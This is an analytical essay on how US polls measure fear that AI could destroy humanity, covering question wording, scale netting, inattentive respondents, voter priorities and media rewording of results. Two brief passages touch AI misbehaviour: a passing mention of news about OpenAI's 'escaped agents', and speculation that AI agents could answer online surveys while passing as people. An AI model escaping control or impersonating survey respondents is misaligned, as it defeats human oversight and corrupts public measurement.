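Ipsos and Politico's pollster let people avoid taking a side, and about one in six did. YouGov offered no such option on its prediction questions for Yahoo News, and Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only if someone volunteered it. The share of Monmouth's respondents who said they didn't know whether AI's threat to the human race worried them rounded to 0%, even though 9% had never heard of the term artificial intelligence and 13% had heard nothing about recent developments in it.

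Few media polls offer an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option. *Measurement Gap*, a paper on how polls measure political knowledge, cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% did. Leaving the option out of factual questions makes people look better informed than they are, because some of them guess correctly. A question about worry has no correct answer, so guessing makes people look more opinionated than they are.

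Removing those who took no side puts the polls on a more equal footing:

| Poll | Headline figure | Took no side | Headline figure among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% | 17% | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, May 2023 | 54% | 15% | 64% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% | Not an option | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 63% | 15% | 74% |
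| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% | 2% | 74% |

The ten-point gap between the two polls from September 2026 disappears when undecided respondents are excluded. Quinnipiac's higher figure may therefore come less from the word "concerned" than from how few people were undecided. The match is probably partly luck, since the questions differ in several other ways. Undecided people might also have split differently from everyone else if they had been made to choose.

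The September Quinnipiac University Poll also shows how much the type of question affects whether people answer. Only 2% gave no answer when asked how concerned they were about human survival, but 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. This is probably because people can say how concerned they are from a feeling, whereas the other question requires a prediction.

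Offering "don't know" lowers both the worried and the unworried shares. If 17% of Monmouth's respondents had chosen it, drawn in equal proportion from every answer, the worried share would have fallen from 55% to 46% and the unworried share from 44% to 37%. Worried respondents would no longer have been a majority, but they would still have outnumbered unworried ones. The option doesn't protect against acquiescence either. In the better of the two panels in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, wording effects were strongest when people could answer "not sure".

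### Asking about one danger at a time

A question that names a danger reminds people of it. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to think of an answer themselves. A vivid example can also attract more people than a general category. When Pew asked in 2002 whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, only 34% chose foreign policy, but 52% chose "the war on terrorism" when that option replaced it.

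All the headline AI questions name the danger, most of them vividly. This must raise the figures, but Pew's 23-point difference on the economy doesn't show by how much. Pew's voters had to choose one issue, so any that came to mind took support from the others, whereas a person can worry about AI, nuclear war and climate change at once.

The lack of a comparison question is a bigger problem than the reminder. Politico could also have asked about the risk of an asteroid destroying humanity, with the same answers from "none" to "almost certain". If 60% had called that risk at least moderate, the 63% for AI would mostly reflect how people use the scale, whereas a figure of only 20% would make the AI result look like a real judgement about AI. The Reuters/Ipsos list of worries allows a weaker comparison. At least 65% were concerned about each item, but the list included gun violence and the national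 debt, which were real problems in 2023, so widespread concern about them isn't surprising.

### How much comes from adding answers together?

All four of the best-known figures are nets. The table shows how far each one falls if only the strongest answer counts.

| Poll | Headline figure | Strongest answer | Strongest answer as a share of the headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 55% | 25% very worried | 45% |
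| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% | 26% strongly agree | 43% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 63% | 17% almost certain | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% | 38% very concerned | 52% |

The strongest answer doesn't come close to a majority in any of the polls. Netting, which combines the strongest answer with milder ones, therefore raises the numbers more than acquiescence or question order does, by 30 to 46 points. It is also the easiest effect to undo, because the results for each answer are usually available.

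Counting only the strongest answer is a stricter test but no fairer. Monmouth is right to include people who are somewhat worried about the human race in its total of worried people. How strict the test is depends on the answer's label. Politico has the second-highest headline figure but the lowest share for its strongest answer, mainly because "almost certain" is a much more extreme claim than "very concerned". If only the strongest answers counted, a scientist who put the chance of catastrophe at 40% would be included in Quinnipiac's figure but not in Politico's.

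The wording can also make the strongest answer easier to choose. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 45% of independents called the risks of AI "very serious". The national figure would be a little over 40%, assuming roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. That national figure is higher than the percentage for any of the strongest answers in the table, probably because the risks of AI include fraud and unemployment as well as extinction.

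People who give strong answers don't always stick to them, either. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) found that people who believed falsehoods about subjects such as climate change and vaccine side effects often gave a different answer when asked again later, even if they had said they were 100% certain. Nobody can say yet whether AI will destroy humanity, so "almost certain" isn't a false belief in the same sense. But if certainty about vaccines is so changeable, certainty about a future event that few people have studied may be too. Some of Politico's 17% might have said "significant" a month later.

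The fairest way to summarize a four- or five-point scale is to report the share of people who chose each answer. If there is only room for one number, the combined share for all the answers expressing concern is better for showing how many people feel some concern, and the share for the strongest answer is better for showing how many feel a lot.

### Careless and false answers

Online panels reward people for completing surveys, so some click through without reading, and a few lie about who they are to qualify. These respondents are one reason the volunteer panels in the acquiescence experiments gave such different results. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found that attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, did not fully solve the problem.

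One result in the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos survey is a reason for caution about its data. Nineteen per cent agreed that violent acts were acceptable to achieve their idea of a better society, and 74% disagreed. The previous August, 83% had disagreed, according to Ipsos' *Very few Americans believe political violence is acceptable* (2022). Ipsos interviewed 1,005 people for that earlier survey, so the difference is too large to be chance. Americans may have become more tolerant of violence in those nine months, or the May sample may have included more people who weren't paying attention.

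Other research suggests that figures like 19% are much too high. In experiments summarised by Polarization Research Lab, median support for political violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier studies. Disengaged respondents tended to answer at random or choose extreme options, and both make a rare opinion look more common. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, some earlier surveys had no "I don't know" option and counted four of the five answers as acceptance of violence. A person choosing at random would have been counted as accepting violence four times out of five.

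Not all of the 19% were careless, though. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI system interviewed people about their answers to a question on political force. Most who said "yes" had misunderstood it, for instance by taking "force" to mean legal pressure. In TribLive, the researcher writes that others were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance to the Nazis. Almost 15% said violence could be justified, but only about 3% of respondents said they had the present-day United States in mind. Someone in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could also have read the question carefully and answered with the American Revolution in mind.

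It's tempting to subtract the 19% from the 61% and conclude that only 42% really saw a risk to humankind. This would be a mistake, even if all of the 19% were careless. Suppose they agree with any statement at all. They then have to come out of the total as well as the agreeing group, which leaves 42 out of 81, or 52%. Since anyone who agrees with everything would have agreed about violence too, there can't have been more of these people than 19%. (There may have been others who agree with whatever sounds reasonable, and the violence item wouldn't catch them.)

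If careless people answer at random, removing them *raises* the figure for AI. Let *c* be the share of the sample who choose between agreeing and disagreeing by chance, and suppose that 3% of everyone else accepts violence. To get 19% overall:

0.5*c* + 0.03(1 − *c*) = 0.19

This makes *c* about 0.34. Those inattentive people would contribute 17 points to the 61% on AI, and the other 44 points would come from the remaining 66% of the sample, so agreement among attentive people would be 67%. A third of the sample is probably too high an estimate of inattention, but a smaller share would still put agreement among attentive people above 61%.

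Random answers pull every result towards what chance would produce. When two of four answer options count towards the result, chance would produce 50%, so random answers make an opinion held by 3% look far more common and one held by 67% look slightly less common. Three of Politico's five options count towards its headline figure, so chance would produce 60%, close to the 63% Politico found. Random answers can't have created the majorities in the other polls, because they would have pulled them down towards 50%.

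Inattentive respondents can distort small percentages more than large ones. Suppose that a tenth of Politico's respondents weren't paying attention and split evenly between the two ends of the scale. They would account for five points of the 17% who said "almost certain", and the share among attentive respondents would be about 13%. Excluding the inattentive respondents would raise the headline figure only from 63% to 64%. This is another reason not to treat the share who gave the strongest answer as the true level of fear.

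AI programs may make the problem worse. An agent that can use a web browser can fill in an online questionnaire, and a capable language model should easily pass a question designed to catch people who aren't reading. This probably didn't matter much in May 2023, but it's a reasonable worry for online polls in 2026. It's hard to guess whether such responses would raise or lower the numbers. A program told to answer like an ordinary American might well select "somewhat concerned" about AI, since earlier polls reported that view, and its answers would look normal. Telephone polls and panels that recruit people by post are harder to infiltrate.

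A later Ipsos poll is the best evidence that careless volunteers didn't produce the 61%. Ipsos repeated the statement in August 2025 with its randomly recruited panel, and 58% agreed. Agreement could have risen in the meantime and hidden an error in the first figure, but it seems more likely that the first figure was roughly right for the question asked.

### Testing the wording on AI itself

On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults questions about AI that were based partly on recent polls by YouGov and Monmouth. Comparing its results with theirs helps check whether a finding depends on one pollster. But the comparison isn't a split-ballot experiment, because each pollster surveyed a different group of people. Any difference in the results could come from the wording, the sample or the weighting.

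Ipsos could have tested for acquiescence by randomly splitting its 4,415 respondents into two groups. One group would see the original statement, and the other would see something like "People will be able to keep the effects of AI from putting the future of humankind at risk". If 61% agreed with the first statement and 22% with the second, acquiescence would be a minor issue. If 50% agreed with the second as well, the 61% would mean very little. With about 2,200 people in each group, a difference of three points, or slightly more after weighting, would be enough to rule out chance. A third version could ask people to choose between the two statements.

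### Do majorities in so many polls settle the matter?

Polls keep finding majorities who see AI as a threat, whatever the flaws of each question. Monmouth found one by telephone with a random sample, and Ipsos found one online with volunteers and again with a random panel. Quinnipiac found one even when it offered an optimistic alternative. Agree-disagree statements, scales of worry, forecasts and estimates of risk have all produced totals above 50%.

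This is good evidence that no single flaw explains all the majorities. The tendency to agree with statements can't explain Monmouth's 55%, a missing "don't know" option can't explain Ipsos's 61%, and volunteers who click at random can't explain the result of a telephone poll. Different errors would have to have pushed each poll above 50%, which would take a series of coincidences.

But the polls also share some features. Their questions all include the danger instead of leaving respondents to raise it, nearly all the polls count moderate and strong answers together, and most use the word "could" when describing AI as a threat. Repeating a poll doesn't remove an error that every version contains, so ten more polls of this kind would add little to what we know about how many people expect a disaster.

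Some fairly similar questions also produced no majority. When YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, only 46% were at least "somewhat" concerned in April 2023, and 36% in late 2024. Jain reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought extinction likely. Listing only the polls with majorities makes the result look more robust than it is.

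The repeated majorities still support the modest claim that at least half of Americans will acknowledge a possible danger to humanity when a pollster describes one. The exact percentage depends too much on the question for a difference of five or ten points between two polls to be meaningful. YouGov's figures suggest that even the majority can disappear when the question is whether AI would cause the end of humanity, rather than whether it could threaten humanity.

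## Does the stated fear affect people's priorities and policy views?

Even people who say AI will probably wipe out humanity rarely treat it as a top political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

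That leaves about 2% of voters (27 minus 25) who gave both answers, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who named AI came from the 73% who didn't think extinction likely, or about one in 18 of that group. If the two answers were unrelated, 6% of the 27% would have given both, or 1.6% of all voters, which is very close to the actual figure.

Because of rounding, the overlap could be anything from just over 1% to just under 3%. At the top of that range, people who thought extinction likely would be nearly three times as likely as others to name AI, but about eight in nine of them would still not have named it.

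The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who ranked AI third would count as not caring.

### How AI ranked against other dangers in 2023

AI also tended to rank low on pollsters' lists of dangers in the spring of 2023. AI Impacts collected most of these lists.

| Survey | What people judged | AI's place | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Worry about seven dangers | 6th | 56% |
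| Public First, March | Risk that each could break down civilisation | 7th | 28% |
| YouGov, April | Concern about nine possible causes of extinction | 5th | 46% |
| YouGov, April | Likelihood of the same nine causes | 7th | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Most likely cause of extinction, from a list of five and "some other cause" | Last | 4% |
| Fox News, May | Concern about 16 issues | 13th | 56% |

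A majority of people can worry about AI and still worry more about most other issues. In the Fox News poll, 12 issues concerned more people than AI did.

YouGov's list also included some far-fetched causes, which provide a baseline that the headline polls lack. 37% of people were at least somewhat concerned that an asteroid would end the human race, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. The figure for AI was 46%, well above both, so people weren't just expressing concern about whatever YouGov named. But it was well below the figures for nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), and a little below those for pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%).

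These rankings are now more than three years old. At the time, ChatGPT had been out for only a few months, and few people had seen AI do anything alarming.

### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterms

In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Far more said the same of the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

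Two weeks earlier, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and human survival. If both polls represent roughly the same public, at least 38% of Americans had that concern but didn't consider AI one of the most important issues for their vote.

*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that in the same AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About as many gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration, while about eight in ten gave it to lowering the cost of living.

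Other pollsters found much the same top issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists Gallup's as the economy, health care and the Iran war. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

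The share of people who choose AI as a priority depends heavily on how many issues they can pick. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) allowed only one, and 1% of likely voters in competitive districts picked AI.

| Poll | Issues each person could choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Several | 35% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Two | 6% |
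| Navigator Research, May 2026 | One | 1% |

Some of the difference may be due to September's alarming news about AI, which came after the two smaller figures, but the question format probably explains most of it. When respondents can pick only one issue, almost every issue below the top few gets a tiny share, even if people care about it. Only 1% of Navigator Research's respondents picked housing, and 2% picked the conflict with Iran.

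The 6% in The Argument's poll is therefore a poor measure of how many people care about AI. But the format doesn't explain why voters who thought extinction was likely named AI about as rarely as everyone else, since both groups had the same two choices.

### Do people want to slow AI down?

Most Americans do want AI companies to slow down when a pollster asks. The fullest set of answers comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September 2026, which interviewed 1,277 adults online. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports these results:

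- 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad, which leaves about a third who took neither side.
- 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to keep a lead over other countries.
- 73% believed that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.
- 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

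Most people also had little confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and many wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards.

At least 16% of respondents (55 minus 39) favoured slowing down without saying that AI was already doing harm. Some of them were presumably thinking of the future, as one would expect if fear of later dangers affects people's policy views.

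The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and gave them four options for what AI companies should do. In the poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

Politico's poll seems to show stronger support for stopping, but many of those respondents would probably have been satisfied with a slowdown, which the poll didn't offer. Landymore reports that 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. The alternative was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, it was the most popular answer. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

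Party affected these answers more than it affected the fear itself. In Politico's poll, Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk to humanity, but 14 points more likely to want a pause (58% to 44%). Harris voters preferred a pause to continuing by 30 points, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided (44% to 40%). In the AP-NORC poll of late September, Labow found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Many Trump voters evidently see a danger but don't want a pause. One reason may be that President Trump had argued that slowing down would help China.

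### Problems with the policy questions

Policy questions have wording problems too, and the most lopsided results tend to come from questions with an answer that is hard to reject. Few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". Quinnipiac found that 91% considered it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, a word that already implies protection from harm. In early 2023, 91% also agreed with GovAI's statement that AI "requires careful management", which people can believe whether they expect extinction or only dislike spam.

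The 2026 Reuters/Ipsos question made people choose between safety and a national lead, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose the lead. When the September AP-NORC poll let adults rate each goal separately, slightly under half called competing with China highly important, according to the Associated Press. Ipsos had asked a similar question in April 2023, and the split was almost the same: 75% said that "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, and 21% chose regulation. Perhaps both Ipsos questions mostly measure a general preference for caution, which was already about as strong as it could get in 2023.

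A single survey can produce very different levels of support for slowing down. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute put several versions to the same 1,001 voters:

| Version | Support |
|---|---|
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% |
| It would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% |
| We should slow down AI development and deployment | 72% |
| We should go slowly and deliberately (after brief arguments) | 82% |

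Some of the difference is reasonable, since a legal ban is a bigger step than going slowly. Still, a campaigner could cite the 82% result and a company could cite the one below half, each to support its own position.

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether wording affected support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It randomly gave 1,000 people one of three versions of the question. One version had no arguments, one mentioned an open letter in which technology leaders asked for the pause, and one mentioned both the letter and its critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively, and YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

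The test was too small to establish that. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 333), or about seven points, before allowing for weighting. The test could easily have missed an effect of five points.

YouGov had also used the second version about a week earlier, when 69% supported a pause. The eight-point drop with identical wording is larger than chance would normally produce. The earlier poll took place just after the letter came out, and its pause question followed one about AI becoming more intelligent than people, so the news or the preceding question may have raised support.

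Most of these questions also don't mention the drawbacks of a slowdown. Quinnipiac came closest by asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still said yes. But delay isn't much of a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Respondents might be less keen if they had to accept a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension.

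A poll by the magazine The Argument found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, said that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000, and that people hadn't thought through what they were supporting.

### Is the fear shallow?

The case for calling the fear shallow is that people who really think extinction likely should want politicians to deal with it before grocery prices, since it would be worse than any recession. Hardly any of the voters The Argument polled wanted this, and their views on extinction made almost no difference to which issues they named.

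Older surveys show the same gap. Half of Morning Consult's respondents called AI humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later, GovAI asked people to rank 15 global risks, and AI came around last. AI Impacts suggests that at least some respondents will say AI will have major consequences when a question prompts them to think about it, but that this doesn't affect their other answers.

People also seem quick to say that the world may end. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 18% of adults thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within ten years, as did 30% of those under 30. It's hard to believe that nearly a third of young Americans were planning their careers around that. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned about humanity ending, before naming any cause, 43% said they were. When it later asked about nuclear weapons, 66% said they were concerned that those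 would end humanity. If that concern had already been on people's minds, more of them should have said yes to the general question.

One reply is that people rank political issues by what politicians can do soon as well as by how bad each problem is. Arthur Brown, a Mississippi Democrat whom Sanders and Catalini interviewed, wanted Congress to work on prices before investigating President Trump, partly because Trump would be gone in two years. He still expected justice "eventually down the road".

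Many people don't expect either party to handle AI well. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on each of 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any issue, compared with 29% on the economy. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ron Theusch, the truck driver in the Associated Press story, mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everyone, and then said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Someone who thinks that has little reason to base his vote on AI, however much he fears it.

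But distrust can't be the whole explanation. In the Ipsos poll, 41% trusted neither party on corruption, the second-highest share for any issue, yet 15% of Navigator Research's respondents picked government corruption as the top priority for Congress, compared with 1% for AI. People do demand action on problems they trust neither party to solve, at least when those problems are familiar.

Another reply is that distant dangers rarely top such lists. Nuclear war isn't among the leading issues in any of the 2026 rankings above, although some people who named the Iran war may have had it in mind. Few would conclude from this that Americans don't fear nuclear war. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering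 or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

Opposition to data centres fits this argument, because people can see and hear a data centre and object to it at a council meeting. According to EconoTimes, 72% told Quinnipiac they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

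This reply is more plausible for people who see a small or remote chance of disaster than for the 27% who called extinction likely. That 27% might expect extinction to happen long after their own lifetimes, but otherwise it's strange that they named AI no more often than everyone else.

Policy answers are the best evidence that the fear has some substance. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least half of all adults gave both answers. Those answers are consistent, even if the people who gave them vote on other issues. But people without the fear often want the same policies. Independent safety standards had 86% support, and 25% of adults weren't concerned about survival, so at least 11% supported the standards without being concerned. A better test would compare people in the same party who see a large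 risk to humanity with those who see none, to find out whether the first group is much keener on a pause.

The fear seems to affect what people say they want from AI companies, but for most of them it's too weak or too abstract to make AI as high a priority as the cost of living. That could change quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. By October 2026, AI was still 29 points behind the Iran war in the AP-NORC poll, even though the news about OpenAI's escaped agents was already out. Perhaps an incident has to hurt ordinary people before it changes how they vote.

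## How did news outlets turn the answers into headlines?

Few people who follow the news read a poll's published questions and results. Most see a headline instead, often from an outlet that has rewritten another outlet's story, and the wording can change with each rewrite. The wording changed this way for the best-known result of May 2023 and for one from September 2026, and most of the changes made Americans sound more frightened.

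### May 2023: from "may risk" to "existential threat"

Reuters ran its story on a Wednesday, and other outlets published their own versions that week, including The Hill (*6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*, 2023), Business Insider and the technology site TechSpot. All three repeat Reuters' figures for Trump voters, Biden voters and Evangelicals, so their writers probably worked from the Reuters story rather than Ipsos's topline.

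| Step | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos's statement | AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful" that they "may risk" humankind's future | – |
| Ipsos's press release | "would risk" | "May" becomes "would" |
| Reuters, first sentence | AI "could put the future of humanity at risk" | The "uncontrollable effects" become AI in general |
| Reuters, second sentence | 61% "believe it could threaten civilisation" | Agreement becomes belief, and risk becomes threat |
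| Reuters, headline | "AI threatens humanity's future" | "Could" disappears |
| The Hill | 61% "believed AI is a threat to humanity's future" | "Could" disappears from the article's main finding too |
| Business Insider | 61% believe AI poses "an existential threat to humanity" | The threat becomes existential |
| TechSpot | "over two-thirds (61%)" believe AI is a threat | Two figures become one |

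The most important change in Reuters' headline was dropping "could," because "AI threatens humanity's future" is a claim about the present. In the same Ipsos survey, 52% agreed with another present-tense statement, that AI is bad for humanity. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 54% said AI *will* threaten humanity. If Ipsos had asked people whether they agreed with Reuters' headline, the result might well have been in the low fifties.

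Changing "agree" to "believe" is a smaller but still real change, since people who "believe" something usually held the view before anyone asked. Reuters went further in one line, reporting that three times as many Americans "foresee adverse outcomes from AI" as don't. This seems to be based on figures of 61% and 22%, a ratio of 2.8, but respondents could be in the 61% without predicting a bad outcome.

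Business Insider described responses to a single statement in three different ways. It said the public as a whole saw an "existential threat", the two sets of voters thought AI "poses risks to civilization", and the Evangelicals strongly agreed that it "can be dangerous for society". A reader would reasonably assume that Ipsos had asked three questions and that the first was about extinction.

TechSpot seems to have mixed up two findings in Reuters' second sentence, that more than two-thirds were concerned about AI's negative effects and that 61% thought it could threaten civilisation. It appears to have attached the words from the first to the number from the second, although 61% is less than two-thirds. Reuters had already changed the first finding. Ipsos asked about concern over "the increased use" of AI, and Reuters added the "negative effects". TechSpot also wrote that 70% of Trump voters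 "expressed higher levels of concern". Reuters had meant that Trump voters were more concerned than Biden voters, and 70% was the share of Trump voters who agreed with the statement.

Unlike the other outlets, TechSpot pointed out that the poll didn't make clear what kind of AI people felt threatened by. It guessed they meant machines "becoming too smart", which may be right, though nothing in the survey supports it.

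### September 2026: one question, four headlines

Politico asked people to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so anyone who wanted a single number had to choose a cutoff on the scale. Three outlets chose the same cutoff, and a fourth chose a lower one.

| Outlet | Headline | Answers added together | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune (from the Anadolu agency) | "Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity" | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | About two-thirds |
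| Common Dreams | "63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity" | The same three | 63% |
| Landymore, in Futurism | "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI" | The same three | About two-thirds |
| Sputnik | Most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real (translated from Chinese) | The same three, plus small 15% | 78% |

The first three headlines use the same 63% but word it differently. "See risk" is close to what people told Politico. "Fear" isn't, because the question was about the size of a danger, not people's feelings, and a person can calmly rate a risk as moderate. "Terrified" has no support. When Quinnipiac asked about feelings two weeks later, 38% were very concerned about human survival, which is still weaker than being terrified.

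Futurism's "now" also implies a change, but Landymore gives no earlier figure, so the article doesn't show that Americans were less afraid in August.

Sputnik and Landymore counted the people who saw a small risk differently. Sputnik included them among those who think AI might destroy humanity, which is how it reached 78%. Landymore grouped them with people who saw no risk, to get a 22% minority who weren't worried. Both sums are correct, but nearly one in five people in Sputnik's 78% majority had called the risk small.

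Outlets also interpreted the top answer differently. Landymore wrote that 17% were almost certain that AI "could wipe us all out", which is a view about what AI is capable of, while Sputnik reported that 17% thought the danger would almost certainly come about, which is a prediction.

An outlet could have written a calmer headline by counting from the other end of the scale: "Nearly half of Americans see no more than a moderate risk from AI." This would have been as accurate as anything in the table, but duller, and editors seem unlikely to have chosen it in a week when AI executives were calling for a slowdown.

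### "Concerned" becomes "fear"

The Quinnipiac University Poll gave its release a careful headline, "73% Concerned About Potential Threat To Human Survival". Two days later, International Business Times published *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). "Could threaten" keeps the uncertainty of "potential threat", but "fear" is stronger than "concerned", and 35 of the 73 percentage points came from people who were only somewhat concerned.

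The word "fear" in the newspaper's headline had already appeared in the release. Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist who commented on the results, described there "a clear theme about the fear of harm coming from AI and its users". He was summing up several questions, including those on daily life and misuse, but the headline writer applied "fear" only to the question about survival.

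Below that headline, the International Business Times article opens with the 91% who want guardrails and the 81% who thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation (14% chose innovation). The outlet evidently thought human survival made a better headline, even though its reporter treated regulation as the main story.

### Were 90% of Americans more fearful than excited?

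A week earlier, International Business Times had published a larger error. Its *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90% of Americans were more fearful than excited by AI's rapid development, citing a poll the research firm SSRS conducted for CNN.

The CNN poll found 75%. According to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026), three-quarters felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, while nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about a different prospect, that AI could surpass human intelligence. 650 KENI's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), on the website of an Alaskan radio station, also has three-quarters, with the remaining quarter hopeful. (The publisher tagged that story "ai-assisted".)

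A Korean report has more exact figures. SSRS interviewed 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September, and 김 (2026), in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, lists these results:

| What CNN asked about | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intelligence one day | 88% | 12% |
| More data centres to support AI | 87% | 13% |
| Fast-moving AI fundamentally changing people's way of life | 82% | – |

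International Business Times therefore seems to have rounded 88% up to 90% and attached it to the wrong question. There is a hint of the mistake a few paragraphs later, where the article gives a different number for the same subject, reporting that 80% had negative feelings about the "quick pace" of AI development. That number probably comes from the 82% in the table. 김's headline makes a similar mistake, saying that nine in ten Americans worry about AI more than they look forward to it, but the exact questions are directly below it.

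The error cut the hopeful minority from 25% to 10%. Other polls show how unlikely the smaller figure was. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported on 7 September that 70% of the more than 7,000 adults surveyed were more worried than excited. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) offered a middle answer and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. To reach 90%, everyone in the middle group would have had to choose concern, along with another 1% of respondents. To reach CNN's 75%, about six in ten of the middle group would have had to choose it, which is plausible when a question has no middle answer and the news is bad.

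The same article also misreported Politico's poll, saying that two-thirds of Americans rated AI's potential to destroy humanity as "moderate", when 26% did. The article's figure included another 37% who had called the risk significant or almost certain, so the mistake made the public sound calmer than it was. The error most likely came from a loose summary like the one under The Express Tribune's headline, which said that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk".

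Some differences between the retellings can't be settled without the questionnaire. The Yeshiva World reports that 48% say AI *is having* a negative effect on their finances, whereas 김 reports that they think it *will* have one. At least one of the two writers changed the tense, and a current harm is quite different from an expected one.

### Who used the numbers, and for what?

The 61% figure was first used in the Reuters story that announced it. Landon Klein, director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters it was "telling" that so many Americans worried about AI's negative effects. He compared the moment to the beginning of the nuclear era and said public perception was "consistent with the need to take action". His institute had organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

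Klein chose his words well, because the poll was consistent with a pause but Ipsos hadn't asked about one. The only action against AI in the survey was a penalty for companies that replace workers, which is very different from the pause the letter called for.

Reuters also quoted two computer scientists who had founded AI ventures. Nobody in the story disputed the 61% figure, but these two took it as a sign that the public was missing something. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, who founded Google X, called the concerns "very legitimate" but said the discussion left out why people were building AI. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, a co-founder of Anyscale, said Americans might not realise how much AI they already used.

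By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had its own survey, with questions closer to its campaign. The institute reported that a majority of Americans considered AI's benefits a good reason to develop expert-level and superhuman systems, and that a majority also considered the risks a good reason not to. In its summary, it stressed that people who acknowledged the benefits still did not give "full-throated support". An AI company with the same results could have stressed the first finding instead.

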